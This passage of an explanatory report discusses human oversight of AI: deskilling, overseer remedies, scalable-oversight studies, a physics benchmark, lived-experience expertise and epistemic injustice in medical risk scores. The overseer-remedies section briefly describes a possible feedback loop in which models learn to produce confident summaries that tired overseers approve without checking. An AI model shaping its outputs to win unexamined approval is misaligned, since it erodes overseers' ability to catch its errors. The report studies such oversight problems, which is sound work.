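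Pedersen and colleagues suggest why the two results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may be real but temporary. Other work on colonoscopy is also fairly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

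The doctors probably searched less hard. They had nearly three decades of experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them. If so, the Polish study found a change in the doctors' habits of attention rather than a loss of knowledge, which would also explain why the effect might disappear once the AI is removed.

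That doesn't rule out Bainbridge's worry. Polyp detection is a mild case of automation, because the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall while the AI adds boxes to the picture. A lawyer who no longer drafts, or a caseworker who no longer interviews applicants because the score arrives first, has given up much more of the work. We can't learn from a few months of colonoscopies what ten years of handing over that much work would do, or what happens to people who never learned the task by hand.

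### Keeping overseers able to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for the developers of AI agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Type of remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's, choose whether to see it at all, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving a risky step |
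| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where human judgement matters, and presents related steps together for review; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the overseer | The employer tracks whether reviews are getting quicker or disagreements rarer, and plants known errors |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI, and learn which errors to expect and how to recognise that their attention is flagging |
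| Workload | Overseers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long or high-stakes work |
| Role design | The employer appoints people with the right expertise, excludes anyone who benefits from an approval, and drops targets for volume |

The experiments above allow a rough check on two of these. In the heart-sound study, half of the physicians recorded their own view first, and this did not make them more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues think the practice could still help to preserve diagnostic skill, and it also leaves a record of disagreements that somebody else can examine.

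Regular practice without AI is the remedy people suggest most readily, often by comparison with pilots who must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It may well protect against the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that people will pay full attention. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate fell in those unaided procedures.

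Measures that don't depend on the overseer's state of mind are more promising. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits keep working even when the overseer's judgement has begun to slip. They admit that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. A caseworker who knows that her manager counts how often she disagrees with the AI can also fake some disagreements.

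Mitchell and colleagues see a further reason for urgency in a potential feedback loop, which is plausible but which they have not measured. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, the next version may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

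One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, at least for experts using a simple tool. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that an overseer has to think critically to use an explanation, and that this ability is the one at risk. An explanation can also be wrong, or can fix the overseer's mind on the system's answer.

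### When the system is better than the expert

Experts have matched AI systems in some cases, but this is becoming less common. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs get about 65% right. According to the World Economic Forum article, the best GPT-4 result was 39% when the test appeared in late 2023, and the leading model now scores about 94%.

Researchers on *scalable oversight* study how people might check systems more capable than themselves. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. It looked as though ordinary users could question a model and work out when it was wrong.

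Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed those data and found a more mundane explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to reach the right answer. Simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest seems to have worked. The participants probably did well in part because they knew things the model didn't.

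This benefit of expertise may not last as models improve. A model might get 75 of 100 questions right, and an expert might know the answers to 10 of the 25 it misses. If she answers those 10 herself and accepts the model's answers to the rest, together they score 85. If a better model misses only 5, and she knows the answer to 1 of them, she can add only one point, though she knows as much as before. She also has to recognise which question that is. If she corrects it but also overrules the model on two questions it got right, they score 94, while the model alone would score 95.

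Recchia and colleagues then tested what happens when people lack that private knowledge. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from a model. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, still below the model's own 75%. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

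In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and they knew it was sometimes wrong. Half also received a list of suggested questions to research. The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model. They also became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

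People who reported medical, legal or language-related experience did no better. But the analysis tested whether medical experience helped across all the questions, including those on contract law and Lojban, so this is weaker evidence against expertise than it seems. In the first experiment, there were 72 cases where someone reached the right answer although the model had initially favoured the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from different replies, which hints at real skill. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deceiving.

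These were mostly non-experts checking models that are now old. In physics, a current system can be compared with leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different branches of the field. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

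The AI's score had looked lower at first because the researchers had marked it wrong on several other problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, the AI's answers to all of those problems proved to be right. If the experts had been overseers with a deadline and the power to overrule the AI, they would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones while reasonably believing they were doing their job.

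But the same experts also corrected the solutions. Their first verdict was unreliable, but the disagreement led them to recheck the calculation, and their second verdict was good enough to settle the matter. So an expert may be able to judge work that is better than her own if she has time to go through it and treats a disagreement as an open question. An accept-or-reject button doesn't give her the time or the option to do this. The method would also miss an error that the expert and the AI both made, since no disagreement would prompt anyone to look again.

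Expertise remained more clearly useful against weaker systems. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, answered a question about a four-dimensional spacetime with formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues count this among the errors that an expert would find obvious. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. On one problem, it took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the question. Experts have to spend longer looking for mistakes as systems improve, and when a calculation costs $3, nobody will want to pay for a day of checking each time. Finding the right expert is also difficult, because the 50 problems cover so many specialities that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

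Chandra and colleagues still think physics needs human experts, mainly to decide which problems are worth solving and to change direction when one proves too hard. In their experience, agents are poor at both, though they say they can't quantify this. Similarly, in the housing office, Green wants the city to decide first whether the forecast is a fair basis for allocating flats at all, a question that even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle.

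It makes sense to stop relying on experts to catch routine errors by approving everything. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that doctors' watchfulness is too unreliable a safeguard for medical AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's alternative, in which developers would test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians before it reaches the market, and experts would then audit random samples of its work over time.

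Sampling would easily have revealed that the heart-sound classifier was failing. An expert who carefully checked 20 of its outputs would expect to find about 2 errors while it was 90% accurate and about 8 once its accuracy had dropped to 60%. Sampling is much less useful for catching rare errors, and it doesn't help a patient whose wrong result isn't in the sample. A hospital could reasonably accept these limits if the system makes fewer mistakes than its doctors do and patients can still get a person to look at their case.

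The city could use its psychiatrist in the same way. She could pick five files a week at random and spend an hour or more on each, instead of glancing at 200 scores a day. She would write down her own assessment first, and where it differed from the score, she and a colleague would find out why before changing anything. She would also have time to call the clinic or the applicant and learn things that aren't in any database.

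## Lived experience as a form of expertise

The city's psychiatrist might phone an applicant and learn facts that aren't in any database. The woman who once applied for a flat herself already knows some of them, including that people sleeping on a friend's sofa tick "has accommodation". She has no degree in housing policy and has never seen the scoring model. If her knowledge counts as expertise, the city has reason to ask her to help judge the system, not just ask whether she was satisfied with it.

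### What experiential expertise is

*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) proposes that evaluations of AI's effects on society should bring together two kinds of expert. Domain experts have training or professional experience in a field such as law or data science. Experiential experts are living through a situation or are close to someone who is, and they may also know a community's culture or values from the inside. The paper compares this to designing an aeroplane, where engineers should judge whether the structure is strong enough and passengers whether the cabin is comfortable.

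*Experiential expertise* is the knowledge a person gains from lived experience, which does not always bring much of it. A man who got his flat within a week went through the same process as the former applicant, but may have learned nothing that would help anyone judge the scores. Experiential expertise is useful to an evaluation only if it helps answer a question about the system.

This expertise also differs from preference, membership of a group and speaking for a group. If the former applicant says she would rather live near her sister, she is expressing a preference. The city may have good reason to respect it, but it isn't evidence about whether the scores are right. A homeless teenager who has never applied belongs to the same group but doesn't know the form. And the former applicant can describe what happened to her without a mandate to say what homeless people want. Collins, Evans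 and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, point out that someone with a stake in a decision can send a representative, while an expert can send only someone equally expert. A charity's press officer could therefore speak for homeless people at a council meeting, but couldn't take the former applicant's place in a test of the form.

Kahn and Kohli developed their proposal partly from research in rural Togo. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who was eligible for cash payments. Privacy and development specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether people could be identified from the data. Villagers worried about what might happen if their spouse, household or village saw the data.

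The researchers nearly missed what the villagers knew. In the first interviews, they asked them to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked people how they would feel if their spouse, their village or the government saw it. This time the villagers had plenty to say. An evaluator who asks people with lived experience the wrong question can easily conclude that they know nothing.

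### Whom machine-learning researchers call experts

People who build machine-learning systems seldom look for knowledge that comes from lived experience. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers that were about building such systems and had terms like "domain expert" in their titles. Fifty-one gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that did give a basis for expertise usually named education or professional standing.

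Researchers mostly asked experts to label data, supply facts or try out the finished system. Díaz and Smith found only four cases where experts helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. At that stage, someone who had been homeless might have questioned using a forecast of emergency room visits to judge who needs a flat.

Díaz and Smith also describe a rare direct comparison between graduate students in social work and members of the local community. Both groups labelled Twitter posts that might help to predict violence. The community members recognised details about gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had trained the students for the task. It is unclear whether the community members' labels improved the resulting model.

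### Contributory and interactional expertise

A credential is evidence of expertise, but people can have the expertise without it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have built a theory around this point, in which *contributory expertise* is the ability to contribute to a practical activity. Their best-known example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the pastures. Collins and colleagues argue that the problem was the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, a subject the farmers knew as experts. Scientists treated it as a problem about how isotopes decay and behave in soil and vegetation, so the farmers seemed to have nothing to add. The city would make a similar mistake if it left the accuracy of its scores entirely to statisticians, because the scores depend on how people fill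 in a form.

*Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to do the work. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. In 2000, he argued with the project's director, Barry Barish, over whether a 40-metre prototype had shown the physicists all they needed to know about noise in the planned 4-kilometre detectors. Collins asked whether running the larger machines in a different configuration could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered this a matter of hard, boring engineering. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test that excluded mathematical questions.

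Even so, understanding a field doesn't by itself give anyone authority in it. Collins and Evans (2015) say in *Expertise Revisited I* that decisions about the detectors should stay with the physicists, who had to take responsibility for them.

The former applicant has something like contributory expertise in applying for a flat, because she has done it. A caseworker who has listened closely to applicants for ten years may have interactional expertise in it. Patients can also gain interactional expertise in medicine, which Collins and Evans believe helped AIDS activists influence research on treatments. But they reject the phrase "lay expertise", because they think it lets people claim a say in technical questions merely by caring about the answer.

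### Standpoint theory and epistemic injustice

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed, gives a reason to expect particular insight from people with little power. Members of a dominated group have to understand how others treat them in order to get by, while members of the dominant group don't need to notice. Brancazio and Levy, in *Do We Still Need Experts?*, stress that people achieve a standpoint together, by comparing experiences and working out concepts that fit them, and not just by belonging to a group.

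One example is Carmita Wood, whose treatment at work helped give rise to the term "sexual harassment". On a reading that Brancazio and Levy discuss, Wood understood what was happening to her before it had a name, which is why she sought support from others. The name made it easier to explain to everyone else. In the housing case, an applicant who thinks she made a mistake on the form may realise, after comparing notes with other applicants, that the question is at fault.

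The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, and distinguishes two forms. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a doctor doubts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people can't understand or communicate their experience because the concepts they need are missing, and their group has had too little part in shaping the shared ones. Before postpartum depression was a recognised condition, a new mother might have had no way to explain what was wrong. A form with no box for sleeping on someone else's sofa similarly keeps a man from communicating his situation, although he understands it.

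### The argument for experiential evaluators

These ideas support an argument for including people with lived experience among those who evaluate an AI system:

1. Some harms are visible mainly to the people who undergo them.
2. Those people can report the harms reliably.
3. The people who currently evaluate AI systems lack this knowledge.
4. So some of the people who have undergone the harms should be among the evaluators.

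Few harms are visible only to the people who experience them. Collins and Evans tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find a limit to what they could learn about sighted life from conversation alone, but found none. By the same reasoning, a caseworker could learn about the sofa problem by listening. The city's analyst, who never meets an applicant, lacks the kind of contact that these blind people had with sighted people all their lives.

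The philosopher Dror argues that outsiders can in principle gain the relevant experience and motivation. Brancazio and Levy reply that someone who wears a burka to learn how people treat women who wear one can always take it off. The city doesn't have to settle this dispute, because asking a former applicant is much quicker than sending the analyst to live among applicants for several years.

Other harms, such as the racial disparity in the Los Angeles housing scores, are invisible even to the people they affect. People with lived experience can't replace the analyst who finds such a disparity, but they may be able to explain it. They might know, for instance, that people in one neighbourhood avoid the hospital whose records are used to calculate the score.

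How reliably people can report harms depends on what they are reporting. The former applicant can describe how she filled in the form, but she is a less reliable source on how many other people ticked the same box or, since she has never seen the model, why her score was low. Collins and Evans give the starker example of parents who saw their children develop symptoms of autism shortly after the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Neither their vivid experience nor their enormous stake gave them a way to tell whether the vaccine was the cause.

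An accurate witness may still have had an unusual experience. The former applicant may be the only person in the city who has ever ticked "has accommodation" while sleeping on a sofa. One true report still proves that the form can produce this error. To find out how common the error is, the analyst could phone 50 applicants who ticked the box. If 15 of them were sleeping on sofas, the city should change the form, and if none were, a note to caseworkers might be enough.

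Two people with the same condition may also disagree. One man with schizophrenia says the form shouldn't ask about stays in a mental health ward, because people will be afraid to answer truthfully. Another says answering the question got him his flat. Both may be right about their own cases. If they disagree about how many people hide their hospital stays, the city can compare a sample of forms with hospital records. If one minds being asked and the other doesn't, they have different preferences, and more data won't show who is right. The city shouldn't choose whichever man agrees with it and then claim to have consulted people with schizophrenia.

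Some evidence suggests that current evaluators lack this knowledge, but it is incomplete. Kahn and Kohli note that one framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI was drawn up by nearly 60 domain experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, but no experiential experts. Díaz and Smith's review also suggests a gap, though a review of published papers would miss lived experience that nobody recorded, such as a data scientist's past homelessness. Brancazio and Levy expect some of the best insights to come from people who combine a marginalised group's standpoint with professional training. Díaz and Smith want developers to document what kind of expertise they sought and why, which would make the gap easier to measure.

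Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, because the city could interview the former applicant once, add the sofa problem to the analyst's list and never call her again. That would address a fault she has already noticed, but the next version of the form will have different faults, and the city needs people who are likely to notice those too. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that depend on how people describe themselves or on how they live with the results, and much weaker for a tool that reads blood samples. Finding out how often experiential experts catch errors that professionals miss would take studies comparing the two. The argument also leaves open whether affected people have a right to a say regardless of what they know.

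### Epistemic justice and control over medical AI

Someone can have the knowledge a decision needs and still be unable to influence it. *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (Pozzi, 2023) describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who could not get medication because of a high risk score. The score came from NarxCare, a system that American doctors and pharmacists use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Kathryn had endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb, and the hospital discharged her without giving her a chance to explain. It later emerged that her record included medication for her pet, which had raised her score.

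*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that cases like this are failures of control as well as fairness. *Meaningful human control* is control that preserves people's agency and responsibility, which takes more than having a person who can intervene. The account the paper adopts has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement of software, people and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can really do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

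They argue that meaningful human control requires tracking, which means that a system responds to the reasons of the relevant people. In pain treatment, the patient is one of those people, and some of her reasons can reach the doctor only if she states them and the doctor takes them seriously. If the doctor unjustly discounts what she says, the system can't respond to those reasons. Preventing such epistemic injustice is therefore one of the conditions for meaningful human control.

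Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which patients' reasons go unheard. A doctor may treat a patient as a source of data, like a scan, rather than as someone with something to say. A patient whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in her ability to contribute. Or a patient may be able to speak but keep quiet because she expects nobody to listen.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio have better evidence for the first of these than for the other two. In one study, clinicians reported that when a new patient had a worrying profile, they declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Other research found that clinicians often cut off communication after seeing a problematic score. For the other two, that NarxCare makes patients lose confidence or silence themselves, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly infer from other settings.

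Doctors can lose control too. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may face legal liability and even lose the right to practise. Like the Polish employment advisers, she is formally allowed to disagree with the system but has good reason not to.

The argument doesn't apply equally to all medical AI. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio chose pain treatment because it depends so much on what patients say, and they accept that their testimony may matter less in radiology. They also warn that inviting patients to take part doesn't guarantee justice or control, since designers may ignore any reason that doesn't fit their own view of the problem.

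Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed the literature and found no robust concept of meaningful human control for health care. But the case for taking patients' reports seriously doesn't depend on having one. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, a doctor who dismisses an accurate report from a patient has less epistemic access than she could have had, and is more likely to miss the system's error.

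### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that critics of medical AI are too quick to allege epistemic injustice. In Hummel's view, they should provide evidence that an injustice is present and that it makes the system's effects undesirable on balance.

On Fricker's account, a doctor who discounts a patient's word does her a testimonial injustice only if the cause is prejudice. If the doctor follows the score out of automation bias, that may be a serious mistake, but it isn't clearly this kind of injustice. The patient may also lack relevant knowledge. Hummel borrows an example from the philosopher Morten Byskov, who points out that airline passengers care deeply about a safe flight but shouldn't have a say in how to fly the plane.

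Hummel finds little systematic research on how often prejudice is the reason people discount testimony in health care. *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of public views on medical AI, identified epistemic injustice as a key harm based on participants' comments, but their concern doesn't show how often it happens.

Even a real injustice might not settle whether to use a system. Hummel argues that justice has to be weighed against other values, such as benefit to patients. A tool that prevented many overdoses might be worth using even if it led doctors to trust some patients' accounts less than they should. Hummel doesn't claim that such a tool exists, only that critics can't rule out the possibility just by calling a tool unjust.

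Hummel separates constructing a problem from tackling it to decide where lived experience matters. Patients' experience may be indispensable in constructing the problem, which includes choosing whether pain treatment should aim for fewer opioid prescriptions or less suffering. Once people have agreed on a goal, the important questions are whether the tool is more accurate than the judgement it would replace and whether it improves care. The distinction is useful, but the sofa problem doesn't fit it neatly. Even if everyone agrees that the city should predict emergency room visits, it may still take a former applicant to explain why the predictions are wrong for people on sofas.

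NarxCare does badly on accuracy, and Hummel agrees that it involves epistemic injustice. It lacks independent validation, and in a study of one of its risk measures, the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite another study, in which 20% of patients flagged for supposedly shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer. These findings are good evidence that patients knew something the scores missed, but they don't show that prejudice led anyone to ignore it. The verdict of epistemic injustice therefore seems too quick by the standard Hummel sets for other critics.

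That difficulty suggests a reply to Hummel. Evidence of prejudice matters if we want to accuse a doctor of injustice, but much less if we want to know whether the doctor should have listened. Kathryn needed somebody to check her record, whatever the doctor's motives were.

Doctors also have reason to listen to patients when a risk score is accurate. Suppose a score is correct for 90% of patients who misuse opioids and 90% of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom misuse opioids, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so about two-thirds of the flagged patients are not misusing opioids. A patient's bare denial may not help the doctor much, since people who misuse opioids may deny it too. But if she says the score counted her pet's prescription as hers, the doctor can call the vet to confirm it.

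Hummel concedes that it would be a mistake to believe patients only when someone can check what they say. In fibromyalgia, for example, pain persists although established tests find nothing. If a clinic accepts only test results as evidence, these patients can never provide any, and demanding it becomes an injustice of its own. Hummel still thinks critics need evidence, but that they should broaden what counts as evidence. An accurate AI system might even support a patient whom a prejudiced doctor doesn't believe.

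An organisation that uses a score should have to test it before relying on it, as Green argues for government algorithms. The organisation is in a much better position to produce evidence about the score's accuracy than a patient is. NarxCare's inputs are not fully public, so a patient can't easily show that her score is wrong, let alone that the system is wrong about people like her.

### Doubts about deferring to testimony

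Brancazio and Levy worry instead that a sincere and competent person can misunderstand their own experience. Someone having a panic attack has real symptoms but may wrongly insist that they come from a heart attack. Adults diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often report that the diagnosis finally made sense of their lives, though some had at first rejected it. Other people can often see patterns in a person's behaviour over many years more easily than that person can.

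A conscientious expert who takes the testimony at face value may leave someone without a concept that would help them, but if she corrects it, prejudice may be influencing her without her noticing. Brancazio and Levy think that experts are sometimes right to correct people but should be far more cautious than they usually are. A diagnosis should add to the patient's understanding of herself rather than replace it. They also doubt that telling individual experts to be humble will achieve much, and would rather see people with a marginalised group's standpoint represented and respected within the professions.

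These doubts are a reason not to accept everything an affected person concludes, but an overseer can still ask what happened to that person. An applicant may be wrong when he tells a caseworker that someone has blacklisted him, but right that three offices have turned him away because of the same out-of-date record. If the caseworker spends the interview arguing about the blacklist, she may never find out about the record.

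## Combining professional and lived expertise when they disagree

If the city asks both its psychiatrist and the former applicant to check an AI system, they may disagree about the same case even though both know things that matter. The city then has to work out what the disagreement means and whose objection should count. Few researchers have compared how different kinds of judge assess the same or similar material, and their studies were small. Their results suggest that professionals and people with first-hand experience often look for different things, so a city that treated one group as the standard would probably miss some problems.

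### Two views of the same conversation

Peer supporters give emotional help based on empathy and shared experience, without diagnosing or treating anyone. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, asked 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore to hold a text conversation with a distressed client played by the language model GPT-4o. The conversations averaged about half an hour. The same model also suggested replies, which the supporters could use, rewrite or ignore. Six mental health professionals (four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each reviewed two recorded conversations.

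The professionals praised the supporters for paraphrasing what clients said and for reassuring clients. But they thought many supporters gave advice before they understood the problem, or assumed feelings the client hadn't expressed. A counsellor criticised one supporter for trying to distract a client by talking about leaves turning yellow. Another client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", which the professionals regarded as a possible sign of danger that called for more questions before any solutions.

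The supporters saw their own work differently. Several believed they had avoided giving advice, and one described trying to make the client feel "like they are in it together". Supporters also sometimes talked about themselves. When one wrote "I am just like you too", a professional thought the remark missed how low the client was feeling. But the same professional praised another supporter for mentioning personal experience without taking over the conversation.

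Sim and colleagues treat the professionals' views as one perspective "rather than a definitive benchmark of correctness". They had recruited the professionals for their training in therapy, not expertise in peer support, which has no agreed standard. They also point out that many models of therapy come from Western psychology and encourage people to talk openly about their feelings. In Singapore, where people often express distress indirectly, brief practical advice may be an ordinary way to show care.

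This is a good reason not to mark every piece of early advice as a mistake, but it is a much weaker defence of the supporter who didn't ask what "escape" meant, because a suicidal client would be in danger under either set of norms.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the simulated client seemed natural. Their answers matched in only 5 of the 12 conversations, about one fewer than expected by chance. In one conversation, the supporter rated the client's realism 7, the top score, and the professional rated it 3.

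Only one professional judged each conversation, so some of these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their kinds of expertise. Peer supporters in Singapore don't always need lived experience, which makes this partly a comparison of training and roles. Most importantly, no real client took part, so nobody could say whether the advice had helped.

The suggested replies, whose design drew on counselling methods, show how a system can favour one side of such a disagreement. Professionals found some of them better than the supporters' own, while some supporters found them generic or "textbook". If developers improved the suggestions using only the professionals' ratings, the system would steer supporters towards professional norms, even though nobody had decided that peer support should work that way.

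### Harms that peer specialists and service users described

For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked with a New Jersey organisation whose staff have themselves recovered from problems such as mental illness or addiction. The researchers showed 16 of these staff, called peer specialists, and 10 service users a set of comic strips about a possible AI tool for recommending services. The two groups met separately so that each could speak freely.

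Many of the harms they described came from advice that sounds reasonable but ignores how someone lives. A system might recommend a service in the next town when there is no bus, or tell someone to get eight hours of sleep when they don't know where they will sleep that night. One peer specialist asked an AI system how to contact a housing authority and got two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist, and a dead phone number.

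Peer specialists also objected to clinical language. They use the term "service user" and emphasize the person's choices, and they worried that a model would use "patient" and emphasize compliance with treatment. One said that terms such as "suicidal ideation" can upset people and make them withdraw. The same specialist warned that some chat systems automatically call the police to avoid liability, which can endanger the person who asked for help.

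Other harms would affect the relationship between the specialist and the service user. A service user who gets a ridiculous answer from the AI may blame the specialist who passed it on, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Participants also worried about who could see records of someone's immigration status or criminal history, and feared that new specialists would learn to operate the AI rather than draw on their own experience.

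Peng and colleagues group the AI's failures as inaccurate, irrelevant or inappropriate. They propose keeping "lived experience in the loop", meaning that peer specialists and service users would help design the system, test it and audit it regularly after launch.

The participants held different views. One specialist feared that colleagues would type at a screen instead of listening, while one service user saw some advantage in an AI that has no feelings and simply answers. Like clinicians, peer specialists have jobs and standing to protect, which may have made them more alert to some risks than to others.

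The study is good evidence of what its participants worry about, but not of how often the harms would occur. They judged comic strips rather than a working system, and the researchers had included some example risks to start the discussion. No clinicians reviewed the strips, so it is unclear which of these problems a clinician would have missed.

### What people look for before and after they see an answer

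Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, made a more direct comparison. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three requests for help in their field, such as a question about breakfast cereal or a student's unfinished algebra problem, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same.

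The professionals' criteria were the most specific. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A model-generated criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar but included no threshold for how much was too much.

Some concerns appeared in only one of the human groups. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before they saw any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while the lay users wrote none at either stage. Before seeing the answers, the lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about layout and the dietitians wrote none. If the developers had consulted only the lay users, they might have produced a clear answer that recommended a harmful diet.

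A few criteria contradicted each other. A model's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian didn't want the term used at all. In algebra, a model's criterion required all the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first so that the student could try it. Teachers and former students also differed. One teacher wanted the answer to tell the student what they had done wrong, while one former student wanted it to guide them towards the right answer before showing the error.

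After reading the AI answers, the groups' criteria became more alike. Dietitians began to ask for bullet points and encouragement, and the models' criteria began to include sugar content, which dietitians had asked about from the start. Szymanski and colleagues think this happened partly because everyone was reacting to the same answers. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that a criterion is right. If all the AI answers leave out the same warning, everyone who reads them first may forget to ask for it.

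The averages are only a rough guide because they come from 20 people and two subjects. The models date from 2024 and received minimal instructions, so current ones might write much better criteria. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone's criteria led to more accurate evaluations.

### What a disagreement can show

When two reviewers disagree about an AI system's reply, one of them may be wrong about a fact. The peer specialist who dialled the housing authority's number could show that it didn't work, and a professional who thought the reply looked fine would have to concede. Reviewers with lived experience can also get facts wrong. A man who lost weight safely on a ketogenic diet might approve of a reply that recommends it to someone whose illness makes it dangerous.

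The reviewers may instead agree on the facts but value different things. Two applicants with schizophrenia, for example, may differ on whether they mind being asked about hospital stays. Similarly, the teacher and the former student could agree on how much students learn when a tutor points out their mistake immediately, and still want different tutors.

They may also have noticed different parts of the same problem. The professionals in Singapore worried that a supporter had missed a sign of danger, while the peer specialist in New Jersey worried about what happens next, if an AI calls the police. The specialist also said that the first thing to ask someone in a crisis is whether they are safe, so a good system could satisfy both by asking about safety and then offering help that doesn't involve the police.

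Many disagreements involve facts, values and different views of the same exchange. Whether early advice makes a client say less is a factual question, while how much time a conversation should spend on feelings is partly a question of value. The supporter also had to reply during the conversation, while the professional could study the recording afterwards. Sim and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations without a real client.

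An organisation can often find out why two reviewers disagree by asking each for a reason and telling it to the other. If the psychiatrist changes her mind as soon as she hears that no bus goes to the clinic she approved, she lacked a fact. If both reviewers accept both objections, the developers should fix both problems. If they still disagree after checking the facts, someone with the authority to choose between their values has to do so, and should record the view that lost. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, because a reply that one reviewer rates 1 and the other rates 5 would get the same score as a reply that both rate 3.

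### An invented example of two groups of reviewers

Suppose the city launches a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, and 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful (all figures in this example are invented). Sixty contain clinical errors, such as telling someone to stop their medication before moving into a shelter. The other 40 are demeaning, such as telling a woman who refused a shelter place that she needs to show more commitment.

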